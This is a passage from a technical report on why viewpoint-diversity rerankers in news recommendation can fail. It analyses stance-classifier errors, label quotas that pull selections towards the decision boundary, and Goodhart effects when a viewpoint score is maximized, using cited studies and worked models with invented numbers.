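This is limited evidence about viewpoint scores, because the phrases distorted the model's estimates of relevance, the other half of the reranker's formula. Many article labels may also be wrong, since they follow the leaning of the source, and some of what the model learned may have been house style. But a viewpoint classifier trained across many issues would probably learn to use the same words, because they predict leaning on all of them.

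Articles that use the other side's vocabulary to object to it are most at risk of being misclassified. A conservative columnist who complains that newspapers call gun owners "extreme right" repeats a phrase that is typical of liberal writing. The reranker could then show this column to a conservative reader as the liberal view.

### The subject itself

An article's subject can also influence its label. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) uses a language model to label the political leaning of American news. When asked to explain its labels, the model associated climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, regardless of the arguments in the article. A model's explanation is weak evidence of what produced its label, so this finding suggests that subject may affect labels but doesn't measure how much.

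*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) provides a possible example from German social media. It compares crowd workers with four language-model annotators on comments under political parties' TikTok videos. All four models marked comments as anti-immigrant more often under videos by the conservative CDU/CSU than under videos by the far-right AfD. Their rates ranged from 24.9 to 37.6 per cent for the CDU/CSU and from 21.6 to 29.7 per cent for the AfD. The crowd workers labelled 5,000 of the comments, and their rates were between 19 and 26 per cent for all parties and no higher for the CDU/CSU than for the AfD. A plausible reason for the models' higher CDU/CSU rates is that the party's videos often deal with migration policy, which draws comments on migration from both supporters and critics.

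A reranker whose classifier does this would treat a report arguing for shorter prison sentences as right-leaning because it is about crime. It would then show a left-leaning reader an argument they probably accept, as if it challenged their views. The problem shrinks if all the candidates cover the same event. *Media Bias Detector* points out that the subject then pushes every label in the same direction, so the differences between the labels still carry information.

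### Tone

People often attack what they oppose and praise what they support, so tone is a useful hint about stance, but language models rely on it too heavily. In *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) sorted three collections of short texts into positive, neutral and negative tone, then checked how well GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognized each stance within each group. Both models tended to label positive texts "support" and negative ones "against", even when the stance was different.

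When the team added an instruction that tone is a misleading clue, the bias grew in four of the six combinations of model and collection. Showing the models four worked examples reduced the bias in all three collections for GPT-3.5 but increased it in two of three for Llama 2. Both models are now old, and the texts were much shorter than news articles.

Evidence from news suggests the habit extends to political leaning. Chatterjee used 9,830 AllSides articles to estimate how an article's tone towards a topic affects whether it is labeled left, center or right. Warmth towards Donald Trump or the Republican Party moved labels to the right, and warmth towards Barack Obama or the Democratic Party moved them to the left. The expert labels showed this pattern too, so tone is part of what people mean by leaning. Models without extra training exaggerated the effect of tone roughly two- to threefold.

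Chatterjee studied how labels changed with warmth towards Trump in 1,424 articles, numbering left 0, center 1 and right 2. Between articles a quarter of the way up the range of warmth and articles three quarters of the way up, the experts' labels moved 0.14 to the right, which narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-4o-mini's labels moved 0.26, or 0.16 after fine-tuning, and Llama-3.3's moved 0.32. Nobody rewrote the articles to change their tone, so other differences between them may explain part of the effect. Llama also supplied the tone scores for every comparison, which could make its own labels look more closely tied to tone than they are.

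Tone alone can produce many false positives. In the hyperpartisan news competition, one team used only a sentiment detector. It classified 62.1 per cent of the test articles correctly, where guessing would give 50, and about 42 per cent of the articles it called hyperpartisan were not.

An investigation into cruelty on dog farms would support the dog-meat ban but be full of grim and angry words. A classifier that treats hostility as opposition would label it "against". A reader who already favours the ban would then get more evidence for it in the slot meant for an opposing article.

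### Text without the issue

A stance classifier normally receives a text and the issue, which this research calls the target. If it can do as well without the target, it must be scoring something other than the text's stance on that target. In *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning*, Yuan, Zhao and Qin (2022) trained BERT with and without the target on tweets about five targets, such as atheism, abortion and Hillary Clinton. BERT's average F1 for "favour" and "against" was 0.69 with the target and 0.68 without it.

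One tweet in the collection mocks Clinton over deleted emails, and BERT correctly labelled it "against" Clinton. BERT still labelled it "against" when the researchers changed the target to the feminist movement and then to atheism, neither of which the tweet mentions. A rule that ignored the tweet instead of the target, and gave every target its most common label, did almost as well, scoring about 0.67.

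The test was easy because the training and test tweets shared the same targets and the same lopsided opinions. On tweets about Donald Trump, a target absent from the training data, BERT scored 0.28 when given the target and 0.11 without it. On a test set that replaced the original targets with others, the scores were 0.47 and 0.32. The model without the target fell further, but the model with it also did badly. Both scored below 0.18 when the target was negated, which made opposing the new target equivalent to supporting the original. Yuan and colleagues' correction, which subtracts the part of the prediction that comes from the text alone, raised the Trump score to 0.41 and the score on replaced targets to 0.57, but it did not improve the score on negated targets.

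Li and Scarton (2023), in *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?*, found part of the explanation in the texts themselves. They studied replies to tweets that spread rumours, with the rumour as the target. Two annotators judged whether a person would need to see the rumour to know the reply's stance. In the test set, 72 per cent of the replies that denied a rumour were clear without it, as "Fake news" is, but only 13 per cent of those that supported one were. On a measure that gives extra weight to supporting and denying replies, a model scored 0.48 overall when it received only the reply and 0.44 when it also received the rumour. On replies that people could not interpret alone, the scores fell to 0.35 and 0.33 respectively.

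Li and Scarton then replaced the rumour with a blank. Among the replies that depended on the rumour, 70 per cent of predictions for denying replies and 40 per cent for supporting replies stayed the same. So a model can be given the issue and still make little use of it. A larger language model, based on Llama, did use the rumour. Its overall score was 0.26 with the reply alone and 0.42 with the rumour as well. It also outscored the other existing models on the supporting and denying replies that depended on the rumour, though its scores there were still low.

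All of these texts were tweets. An article has more room to name the issue, but it also discusses several issues, so a classifier has more ways to attach an opinion to the wrong target. Suppose a politician proposes to repeal the dog-meat ban, and a columnist who supports the ban writes a furious piece against the repeal. A classifier that detects opposition without checking its target would label the column "against" the ban, and a supporter of the ban would get a column they agree with instead of an opposing one.

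### Quotations

Quotations carry much of the opinion in news, so a classifier may learn to treat quotation marks as a clue to bias. Van den Berg and Markert expected this of a model that sees one sentence at a time. They tested whether fine-tuned RoBERTa could find sentences with informational bias, meaning facts or quotations that can sway readers' opinion of a person or organization without openly biased wording. The model found 55 per cent of the biased sentences that occurred in quotations and 28 per cent of those that did not. A version that also received three outlets' articles on the same event found 61 and 39 per cent, so the added context helped more outside quotations.

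Of the sentences that RoBERTa marked as biased, 57 per cent were not biased, but the experiment did not count how many of these were quotations. One team in the hyperpartisan competition deleted all quotations because they may not represent the author's view. It came 16th, with 74.2 per cent accuracy, but its system differed from the others in too many ways to show whether the deletion helped.

An article that quotes the other side to rebut it is the clearest example of how these cues could mislead a reranker. For example, a column that supports the ban might quote the dog-meat trade association at length and answer each of its claims. The column would contain the association's name, its favourite phrases and its complaints about the law, and the columnist's own tone would be hostile. These cues all point to "against", and only the argument shows that the columnist supports the ban. The experiments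 tested each cue separately, so their combined effect on a score is an inference, but a classifier that relies on them could be very confident about this column and wrong.

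## Why label quotas combined with relevance favour articles near the decision boundary

A column that defends the dog-meat ban but is labelled "against" does no harm until a reranker shows it to a supporter of the ban. A label quota makes this more likely because it reserves places for articles with the opposing label and fills them by relevance, and a supporter of the ban probably finds the column more relevant than an article that attacks the ban. Nobody appears to have measured this effect on a live news recommender. The argument for it relies on calculations with invented numbers, experiments in which people choose news, and tests of quota systems that rank people instead of articles.

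### Wrong labels in a pool with few opposing articles

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 articles in a pool oppose the reader's view. A classifier labels 80 of these as opposing (80 per cent sensitivity) and wrongly gives the same label to 90 of the other 900 (90 per cent specificity). Its accuracy is 89 per cent, but only 80 of its 170 opposing labels, or 47 per cent, are correct.

A false positive rate of 10 per cent is a reasonable assumption, since Gemini labelled 15 per cent of supportive articles "oppositional" in the 2025 Korean test. The assumption that one article in ten opposes the reader is more doubtful. The share was about a third in K-News-Stance, though it would be smaller in a live pool with many neutral reports.

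Wrong labels can make a quota counterproductive even before relevance is considered. Suppose the editors know that a tenth of the pool opposes the reader, and reserve exactly one place in ten for articles labelled as opposing. Ten articles drawn at random would include one truly opposing article on average. Under the quota, the article in the reserved place is truly opposing 47 per cent of the time. The other nine places add about 0.2 opposing articles on average, because only 20 of the 830 articles without the label are truly opposing. The total of about 0.7 is lower than in the random draw because 17 per cent of the pool has the label, but labelled articles get only 10 per cent of the places.

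*Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Celis, 2020) found the same effect in a simulation of hiring. The simulation selected 100 people from a pool of 500, of whom 60 per cent belonged to a majority group and 40 per cent to a minority group, with equally good scores in both groups. About 40 per cent of the minority labels were wrong, compared with 10 per cent of the majority labels. Picking the 100 highest scores gave the majority about 60 places. Requiring 50 people with each label gave it about 65, because about 20 of the 50 people labelled as minority belonged to the majority.

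### What ranking by relevance adds

So far, we have assumed that every article labelled as opposing is equally likely to fill a reserved place. But a reranker fills those places with the ones that have the highest relevance. A false positive is actually neutral or on the reader's side, so if relevance rises with agreement, false positives will on average have higher relevance than genuine opposing articles.

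A simple model shows how much this matters. Assume that relevance follows a normal distribution in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is −*d*/2 for genuine articles and +*d*/2 for false positives, so *d* is the gap between the groups. For an article with the opposing label and relevance *r*, the odds that it is genuine are the ratio of the group sizes times the ratio of the two normal curves:

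odds = (80/90) · exp(−(*r* + *d*/2)²/2) / exp(−(*r* − *d*/2)²/2) = (80/90) · exp(−*d* · *r*)

At *r* = 0, halfway between the two means, the odds that an article is genuine are 80 to 90 for any gap *d*, so 47 per cent of articles there are genuine, as before. With *d* = 1, the odds at *r* = 1.5 are about 0.2, or one genuine article for every five false positives. The odds keep falling as relevance rises, and the reranker picks the articles with the highest relevance scores.

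The expected number of genuine articles among the ten most relevant comes from finding the cutoff *t* above which ten articles lie:

80 · [1 − Φ(*t* + *d*/2)] + 90 · [1 − Φ(*t* − *d*/2)] = 10

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*, and the first term is the number of genuine articles, which equals 4.7 for *d* = 0, 2.4 for *d* = 0.5 and 0.9 for *d* = 1. These gaps are not extreme. A randomly chosen false positive is more relevant than a randomly chosen genuine article 64 per cent of the time at *d* = 0.5, and 76 per cent of the time at *d* = 1. A list with only three places, like Blendle's, is more selective and would hold on average 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2 genuine articles for the same three gaps.

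The quota still helps in this model. If all 900 other articles have the same relevance distribution as the false positives, ranking the whole pool by relevance at *d* = 1 puts an average of 0.05 opposing articles in the top ten, compared with 0.9 under the quota. But a dashboard that counts labels would show ten opposing articles under the quota.

All these numbers depend on the model's assumptions. If relevance varied more among genuine articles than among false positives, the odds would shift back towards genuine articles at very high relevance. The relevance gap between false positives and genuine opposing articles may also be smaller than the gap between agreeing and opposing articles in general. A false positive often gets its label because it shares words or sources with the other side's articles, and a recommender that compares texts would score it lower for the same reason. For example,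 a text-based recommender might give the dog-meat column a low score because it quotes the trade association so much, even though a supporter of the ban would enjoy it. A recommender that learns from the clicks of similar readers would be more likely to score it highly.

### How far relevance follows viewpoint

The size of *d* depends on how strongly a recommender's relevance scores follow viewpoint. Some recommenders directly raise an article's relevance score when its stance matches the reader's. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, used a recommender that based 40 per cent of an article's score on a prediction of whether the reader would vote it up, 30 per cent on how well its topics matched the reader's interests, and 30 per cent on how well its political stance matched the reader's.

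Most recommenders learn the link from behaviour, and readers prefer articles on their own side. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) had people choose from ranked lists of news and fitted a model to their clicks. The model reproduced a preference for like-minded articles and for those at the top of the list.

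This preference competes with other influences, however. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2026), 370 Americans each chose one article from a list of ten on climate change, immigration, gender policies and vaccination. They could see each headline and whether the article leaned left, center or right. Some also saw counts of likes and shares, which the researchers had assigned at random. In an analysis of 1,328 of these choices, half of them made without the counts, adding the reader's and the article's stance to a statistical model significantly improved its fit overall, but not for immigration. The counts alone predicted clicks better than stance alone. Giving the least liked article in a list the highest counts would raise its estimated chance of a click from 4–8 per cent to 12–24 per cent. A recommender trained on such clicks would learn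 much that is unrelated to viewpoint, which would shrink *d*.

The strength of the link also varies by reader. Earl, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Political Coordinates*, used survey data to simulate 1,000 American readers whose chances of reading an article depended on its topic and leaning. One simulated reader, a solid liberal, had a 0.94 probability of reading a very liberal article on abortion, 0.65 for a centrist one, 0.21 for a conservative one and 0.10 for a very conservative one. A reranker that used these probabilities as relevance would show this reader every centrist article mislabelled as conservative before any genuinely conservative one.

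When the simulated system recommended articles from readers with opposing views instead of like-minded ones, the average click rate fell from 0.64 to 0.41. It fell from 0.77 to 0.37 for core conservatives, but only from 0.41 to 0.37 for politically disengaged "bystanders". The researchers wrote the preferences into the simulation, so these figures show the effects of assumed preferences rather than measuring real ones. Still, they suggest that false positives would displace genuine articles most for strong partisans, who are probably the main readers viewpoint quotas are meant for.

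Alam and colleagues compared the machine-labelled stance of articles that 1,174 German readers had chosen with the stance of the articles that four recommenders then suggested. On whether refugees should come to Germany, recommendations from the simplest recommender, which matches words, leaned the same way as the reader for 600 people and the opposite way for 358. Recommendations from RippleNet, which uses only the people, places and organizations in an article, leaned the same way for 470 and the opposite way for 471. Across all five of the study's questions on refugees, the stance of the text-based recommendations correlated with the reader's, while the stance of RippleNet's did not.

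Part of this correlation may come from the data collection, since readers made most of the test choices from text-based recommendations. Among 177 readers who chose from random suggestions, only one of the three text-based systems showed a consistent correlation. Nobody had checked the stance labels.

None of these experiments provides a value for *d*. To estimate *d*, researchers would need people to judge the stance of articles a classifier had labelled opposing, then compare the relevance scores of the genuinely opposing articles with those of the false positives.

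### Quotas that rank people

The closest measurements of the whole mechanism come from systems that rank people. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested a reranker that LinkedIn developed for recruiters. It reorders a list sorted by score so that each group's share of the top places matches its share of the population. They ran it on 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes. In one run, it used people's stated gender and the race that crowd workers perceived in their photographs. In the others, it used gender and race that software inferred from names or faces.

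Men held most of the top chess ratings. One program that inferred gender from names mistook eight highly rated Asian men for women. The reranker counted these men towards the women's share, so it moved women up less than it did with correct labels. Women ended up with less of the viewer's estimated attention than in the original list, which had no quota. Among the founders, all five people the software labelled as Hispanic men were White or Asian, so everyone counted towards that group's share was misclassified.

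The damage varied. Among the equestrian athletes, the lists based on inferred labels were closer to the list based on correct labels than to the original list. In the team's simulations, where scores were unrelated to group, the lists became less balanced roughly in proportion to the labelling errors. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2022) confirmed on synthetic data that wrong group labels undermine such rankings.

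Mehrotra and Celis explain why label errors are concentrated among the top scorers. Suppose that most members of group A score higher than most members of group B, and a selector takes the highest scorers among people labelled B. If the pool is much larger than the number of places, most of those selected really belong to A. The same effect occurs in the news model, where A is the reader's own side. A second simulation tested this by selecting 100 of 2,000 job candidates, with lower scores for Black candidates and a varying share of wrong race labels. On a fairness scale where 1 is best, selecting without any quota scored 0.74. A method that estimated group membership from the labels alone fell towards that level as the errors increased. A method that also used each person's score to estimate group membership stayed above 0.94.

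The same reasoning applies to news. A high relevance score is evidence about an article's viewpoint, and a quota based only on labels does not use that evidence. The analogy with chess is imperfect because an article's relevance depends on the reader, unlike a player's rating.

### The pull towards the decision boundary

The search for the most relevant article that still has the opposing label resembles a known attack on classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier change its label, such as a photograph with a few changed pixels. To find one, an attacker starts from an input *x*₀ and looks for

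the *x* with the smallest distance to *x*₀, subject to *p*(*x*) ≥ 0.5,

where *p*(*x*) is the classifier's probability for the label the attacker wants. The quota looks for

the *x* in the pool with the highest relevance, subject to *p*(*x*) ≥ 0.5,

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of "opposing". If relevance falls as articles move away from what the reader likes, the two problems have the same form, with the reader's ideal article as *x*₀.

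When a quota requires an article with the opposing label, the most relevant article that qualifies lies on the decision boundary. Suppose the best article had a 0.8 probability of having that label. An article slightly closer to the reader's own views would be more relevant and, with a probability of 0.79, would still meet the quota, so the article at 0.8 cannot be the best. The same argument rules out every probability above 0.5, but at 0.5 a further step would lose the label. This assumes that the reader's ideal article does not have the opposing label, and that moving towards the reader's views always raises relevance and lowers the probability.

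A real pool contains a limited number of articles, so the reranker tends to select those that lie near the boundary and suit the reader well. Relevance also depends on an article's subject, freshness and popularity, so the reranker can still select a highly relevant article far from the boundary. How strongly it favours articles near the boundary depends on how closely relevance follows viewpoint.

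Articles near the decision boundary are the ones a classifier is least sure about. If it is well calibrated, its labels at a probability of 0.55 are wrong 45 per cent of the time and its labels at 0.95 only 5 per cent of the time. But calibration on one pool does not carry over to a pool with a different share of opposing articles. If a classifier is well calibrated on a pool in which half the articles oppose the reader, the text of an article it scores at 0.5 is equally typical of opposing articles and others. In a pool where one article in ten opposes the reader, an article with that score therefore has only a one in ten chance of opposing the reader. A classifier that is well calibrated on the right pool can still be miscalibrated among the most relevant articles. If two articles both score 0.6 and a supporter of the ban likes one of them much more, that one is less likely to oppose the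 ban.

Reranking differs from an adversarial attack in two ways. The reranker does not edit articles, so the only errors it can find are articles that the classifier already mislabels, whereas a publisher could rewrite a text to change its label. An attacker also changes the input too little to alter its true class, so the new label is wrong, but an article near the boundary may be correctly labelled as opposing the reader's view.

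A quota can also favour misclassified articles that are far from the decision boundary. The classifier might give the pro-ban column a probability of 0.97 for "against", and the column could still be highly relevant to a supporter of the ban. The quota accepts any article labelled "against", so it treats this column the same as an article at 0.51. Raising the threshold would exclude the article at 0.51 but keep the column.

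### When the effect disappears

The table shows the model's results for four pools, including how many of the ten most relevant articles with the opposing label are correctly classified. The classifier's sensitivity is 80 per cent in every pool, and all the numbers are invented.

| Pool | Articles with the opposing label | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 articles, 100 opposing, specificity 90% | 170, of which 80 genuine | 4.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
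| 10,000 articles, 1,000 opposing, specificity 90% | 1,700, of which 800 genuine | 4.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 articles, 500 opposing, specificity 90% | 450, of which 400 genuine | 8.9 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 articles, 100 opposing, specificity 99% | 89, of which 80 genuine | 9.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

If relevance has nothing to do with viewpoint, *d* is 0, and the displayed articles are as accurate as the label is in general. In the first pool, more than half of them are still wrong. RippleNet's recommendations and quotas that ignore personal interest may come close to this case. The system by Li and colleagues lets editors replace relevance with another quantity, such as recency, and false positives are unlikely to be newer than genuine opposing articles. For readers who seek out the other side, *d* could be negative, and ranking by relevance would then remove false positives.

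Adding genuine articles helps only if their number grows faster than the number of false positives. A pool ten times as large with the same proportions makes the result worse, because the reranker can choose from more errors that suit the reader. The result improves if the pool has a larger share of opposing articles or the classifier produces fewer false positives, but a wide gap still worsens it in both cases, as the last column shows.

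The effect also disappears when the quota takes every article with the opposing label, as when only three articles have that label and the quota reserves three places. But relevance may already have influenced which articles entered the pool. A retrieval step that keeps the 20 articles closest to the one just read can favour false positives before the quota applies.

### Moderate articles near the boundary

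A defender of label quotas could argue that the pull towards the boundary is useful, because articles near it may oppose the reader's view only mildly, and readers may accept these more easily than a furious attack. Too much disagreement can harden people's views, so a reranker that selects the mildest opposition might do more good than one that selects the strongest.

Some evidence supports the claim about readers. Liu and colleagues gave half of their 102 American participants sliders for adjusting the politics of their recommendations on each of 11 topics. They measured extremeness on a scale from 0 (center) to 2 (very partisan). Participants with sliders who started with moderately or highly extreme recommendations moved their recommendations about 0.4 towards the center. Recommendations for those without sliders changed little. People who started with the least extreme articles moved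 slightly the other way, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suggest that readers look for a comfortable level of extremeness.

But the range of political positions in the recommendations narrowed in both groups, so the preference for milder articles did not extend to opposing ones. Each starting group had only 34 people, split between those with and without sliders, and the extremeness ratings were for outlets, not individual articles.

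A probability measures the classifier's confidence, not the article's mildness, so the defence is weak where it assumes that a probability near 0.5 indicates mild opposition. An article that calmly but unmistakably argues for a longer transition period before the dog-meat ban could score 0.95. One that scores 0.52 might be a mild objection, a neutral report with several angry quotations, or a mislabelled pro-ban column. Of these, only the mild objection gives a reader who supports the ban what the defender of the quota wants.

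The model can be adjusted to favour this defence. Suppose that half of the 80 genuine articles are moderate and suit the reader as well as the false positives do, while the other half are strongly opposed, with a gap of *d* = 1. A random draw of ten from the 170 labelled articles would contain about 2.4 moderate articles, 2.4 strongly opposed ones and 5.3 false positives. Ranking by relevance gives 3.0, 0.3 and 6.7. It does select more moderate articles, as the quota's defenders would hope, but it adds even more false positives and removes almost all the strongly opposed articles.

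How far this holds on a real site depends on how many articles near the boundary are mild objections. Human readers could judge this by rating the displayed articles on a scale like the seven-point one that Draws and colleagues use. Editors who want moderate opposition could also use such a scale to select for it directly, since a quota on labels leaves its strength to chance and the reader's tastes.

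## Why maximizing a viewpoint score favours unusual and confidently misread articles

A label quota treats articles scored 0.51 and 0.99 alike, so ranking by relevance can favour articles near the decision boundary. A reranker that maximizes a viewpoint score instead favours the highest-scoring articles in the pool. An article can score very high because it strongly opposes the reader's view, or because the classifier has badly misclassified it. Nobody appears to have measured which is more common at the top of a news recommender's ranking. Statistical theory shows what the answer depends on, and experiments with search engines have found related failures.

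### Harder selection with ordinary errors

The model behind regressional Goodhart treats the classifier's score *M* as an article's true viewpoint *G* plus an error ξ:

*M* = *G* + ξ

Suppose viewpoint is measured on a scale where 0 is the average article in the pool, positive numbers mean opposition to the reader's view, and one unit is the standard deviation of the true viewpoint. Suppose also that the score's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 and is unrelated to the true viewpoint. The variance of the score is then 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the true viewpoint accounts for 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of it. An article's true viewpoint is on average 0.8 times its score, so an article that scores 3 has an expected true viewpoint of 2.4.

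In a pool of 10,000 such articles, the 1,000 with the highest scores have an average true viewpoint of 1.57, the top 100 average 2.38 and the top 10 average 3.01. If strong opposition were the only aim, the reranker should choose only the highest-scoring articles.

*Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) uses the term maximization bias for the overestimate that results from choosing the highest prediction, and illustrates it with two advertisements that both have a true click rate of 0.5. A model independently predicts either 0.4 or 0.6 for each, with equal chances, so its predictions are right on average. The system then shows whichever advertisement has the higher prediction. At least one gets 0.6 three times out of four, so the average prediction for the winner is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. The advertisements are equally good, so the harm is only that the system expects too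 many clicks.

Fan and colleagues also measured the bias in larger systems. In simulated data, a model overestimated the clicks on its top 2 per cent of items by 8.6 per cent. A neural network trained on records from the advertising company Criteo overestimated them by 3.2 per cent, and by 1.6 to 2.3 per cent after standard calibration. The test data had a lower click rate than the training data, as is usual in advertising, so selection may not explain all of the overestimate. These errors are modest, but much larger ones arise when the classifier handles some articles far worse than others.

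### A hundred odd articles among 10,000

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 10,000 articles, 9,900 are ordinary news analysis and opinion, and the classifier's error on them has a standard deviation of 0.5, as before. The other 100 are satire, debate transcripts, and press reviews that compile other papers' editorials. Such texts were rare in the classifier's training data, and its error on them has a standard deviation of 3. True viewpoints vary equally in both groups.

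The scores of ordinary articles have a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.12, and those of odd articles √10, or 3.16. To find the 100 highest scores, look for the cutoff *t* that satisfies

9,900 · [1 − Φ(*t*/1.12)] + 100 · [1 − Φ(*t*/3.16)] = 100

The cutoff is about 2.69, which selects about 80 ordinary articles and 20 odd ones. The odd articles therefore take a fifth of the places, though they make up only 1 per cent of the pool. The average score above the cutoff is 3.06 for the ordinary articles and 4.45 for the odd ones. On average, the true viewpoint makes up 80 per cent of an ordinary article's score but only 10 per cent of an odd one's, because the variance of the error in odd articles is nine times that of the viewpoint. The average true viewpoint is therefore 2.45 for the selected ordinary articles and 0.44 for the selected odd ones, and the average over the whole list is (80 ×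 2.45 + 20 × 0.44)/100 = 2.05.

The same steps with a list of ten give a cutoff of 4.2, about nine odd articles and an average true viewpoint of 0.82.

| Articles selected | Odd articles among them | Average score | Average true viewpoint | True viewpoint if the pool had no odd articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 20 | 3.33 | 2.05 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 9 | 5.57 | 0.82 | 3.01 |

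As fewer articles are selected, their average score keeps rising, while their true viewpoint rises and then falls. The top ten still oppose the reader more than a random draw, which would average 0, but much less than the top 1,000 do. A three-article list, like Blendle's, would almost always contain only odd articles.

The change is sudden because the odds that an article is odd grow exponentially with the square of its score *m*:

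odds = (100/9,900) · (1.12/3.16) · exp(0.35 · *m*²)

The chance that an article is odd rises with its score, from 1.4 per cent at a score of 2 to 8 per cent at 3, 49 per cent at 4 and 96 per cent at 5. The expected true viewpoint is 2.2 for an article that scores 3 and 0.65 for one that scores 5, so the article that scores 3 is the better choice.

The classifier's errors on odd articles are large but random here, but such errors can also be systematic. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example from language model training. A model produces two common answers, each 49 per cent of the time, and a rare one 2 per cent of the time, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score gives 60 per cent weight to quality and 40 per cent to an irrelevant feature that the rare answer has a lot of, so the scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Higher scores go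 with higher quality across the model's usual output, but a system that always picks the highest score picks the worst answer, with a quality of 0.4, while a random draw from the model's output would average 0.74.

News classifiers use irrelevant features, such as names, phrases and tone, as cues for viewpoint. A press review of the dog-meat trade's angriest editorials contains a higher concentration of the trade's name, phrases and tone than most reasoned articles do, though its compiler may have taken no position. If those cues raise the score, the review could outscore a calm and thorough argument against a ban on the trade. This is an inference from experiments on single cues, none of which looked at which articles had the highest scores.

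### Probabilities and open scales

Many classifiers return a probability, which cannot exceed 1, but they usually compute it from the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which have no limits. The log-odds are 0 at a probability of 0.5, 3.5 at 0.97 and 6.9 at 0.999. Sorting by probability alone gives the same order as sorting by log-odds, so the additive model applies to both.

Probability and log-odds scores produce different rankings once the reranker adds relevance. With a weight of *w* = 0.5, an article with a probability of 0.999 leads one at 0.97 by only 0.029 in viewpoint score, and a relevance advantage of 0.03 reverses their order. Relevance therefore mostly determines which articles are selected among those with probabilities near 1, much as it does under a quota with a high threshold. In log-odds the lead is 3.4, which no difference in relevance on a scale from 0 to 1 can offset. Extreme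 errors are most dangerous in rerankers that use log-odds, another open-ended scale, or the distance between an article and what the reader usually sees.

### When selection helps, stalls or harms

The tail of the error distribution describes how quickly errors become rare as they get larger. In a normal distribution, large errors become rare extremely fast. Very large values are much more common in a power-law distribution, which describes the sizes of cities fairly well, and statisticians call its tail heavy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed the additive model for several kinds of tail, assuming the error is independent of the goal.

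If the true value and the error are both normally distributed, the average true value of the selected articles keeps rising as selection gets stricter, as with the ordinary articles. If the true value lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, the average rises and then stalls. However large an exponential error already is, the expected amount by which it goes further is the same, so beyond a certain point a higher score gives no new information about the true value. For example, if true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error averages 0.1, the average true value is 0.9 in the top tenth of articles, and it is still 0.9 in the top hundredth and the top thousandth.

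With a power-law error and the same bounded goal, the average goal value of the selected articles first rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back to the pool average. The larger a power-law error already is, the further it can be expected to extend, so the highest scores are almost entirely error. Since the error is unrelated to the goal, articles chosen for it are no better than a random draw. This result depends on how the two tails compare. When the goal also follows a power law and has a heavier tail than the error, an extreme score most likely reflects an extreme true value, and the score becomes more reliable towards the top.

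In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved similar results for a system that accepts everything above a threshold. When the error is heavy-tailed enough compared with the goal, the accepted items' average advantage over a random draw shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. When the error is independent of the goal and its tail is light enough, their average true value grows without limit. The paper also examined reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training. One model's scores for 16,000 computer-written texts were roughly normally distributed, which suggests that its errors have light tails. This is the best evidence that maximizing a score may be safer than the theorems about heavy-tailed errors imply. But it comes from scores for chatbot text, not errors on news, and Kwa and colleagues expect that errors are not independent in practice.

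Theorems about light-tailed errors also describe the limit as selection becomes ever stricter, which can be far from any real list. The pool with 100 odd articles satisfies their conditions, since its errors follow a mixture of two normal distributions and are independent of the true viewpoint. The average true viewpoint of the selected articles does eventually recover, but in an unlimited pool of the same composition it would return to 2.05 only once the reranker selected about one article in 800 billion.

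Independence matters as much as the tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. For a normal goal and a normal error, the expected true value at high scores is the score multiplied by

(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. With *c* = 0 this gives the 0.8 and 0.1 of the ordinary and odd articles. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove the result for goals that vary more than the error, and find that dependence then changes the size of the gain but does not turn it into a loss.

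Satire may be different, because its error can be larger than its viewpoint and in the opposite direction. A satirist who supports the dog-meat ban might write a mock tribute to the trade, and a classifier that takes the tribute literally would score it higher the more savagely it mocks the trade. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 9, as for the odd articles, and *c* is −2. If the quantities are jointly normal, the ratio still holds and is now −1/6, so an article that scores 6 has an expected true viewpoint of −1, which is on the reader's own side.

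Heavy-tailed errors do more harm when they also depend on the goal. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors occur mostly where the goal is small, and selecting on the score drives the goal down to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the goal falls without limit, although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal. Only the tail of the error varies, and it is heaviest where the goal is lowest. For a news site, the equivalent would be a classifier whose rare extreme errors mostly affect articles that agree with the reader.

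A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows that a test can correlate strongly with the true result overall and still select a poor option. They drew 100,000 settings for a simple recommender and chose the one with the best test result. The test assumed that users' tastes shift slowly in response to what they see, but the tastes actually shifted quickly. Across all the settings, the test result and the true result had a correlation of 0.8, yet the chosen setting had a true result of 986, while the best available was 56,539.

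### Evidence from search engines

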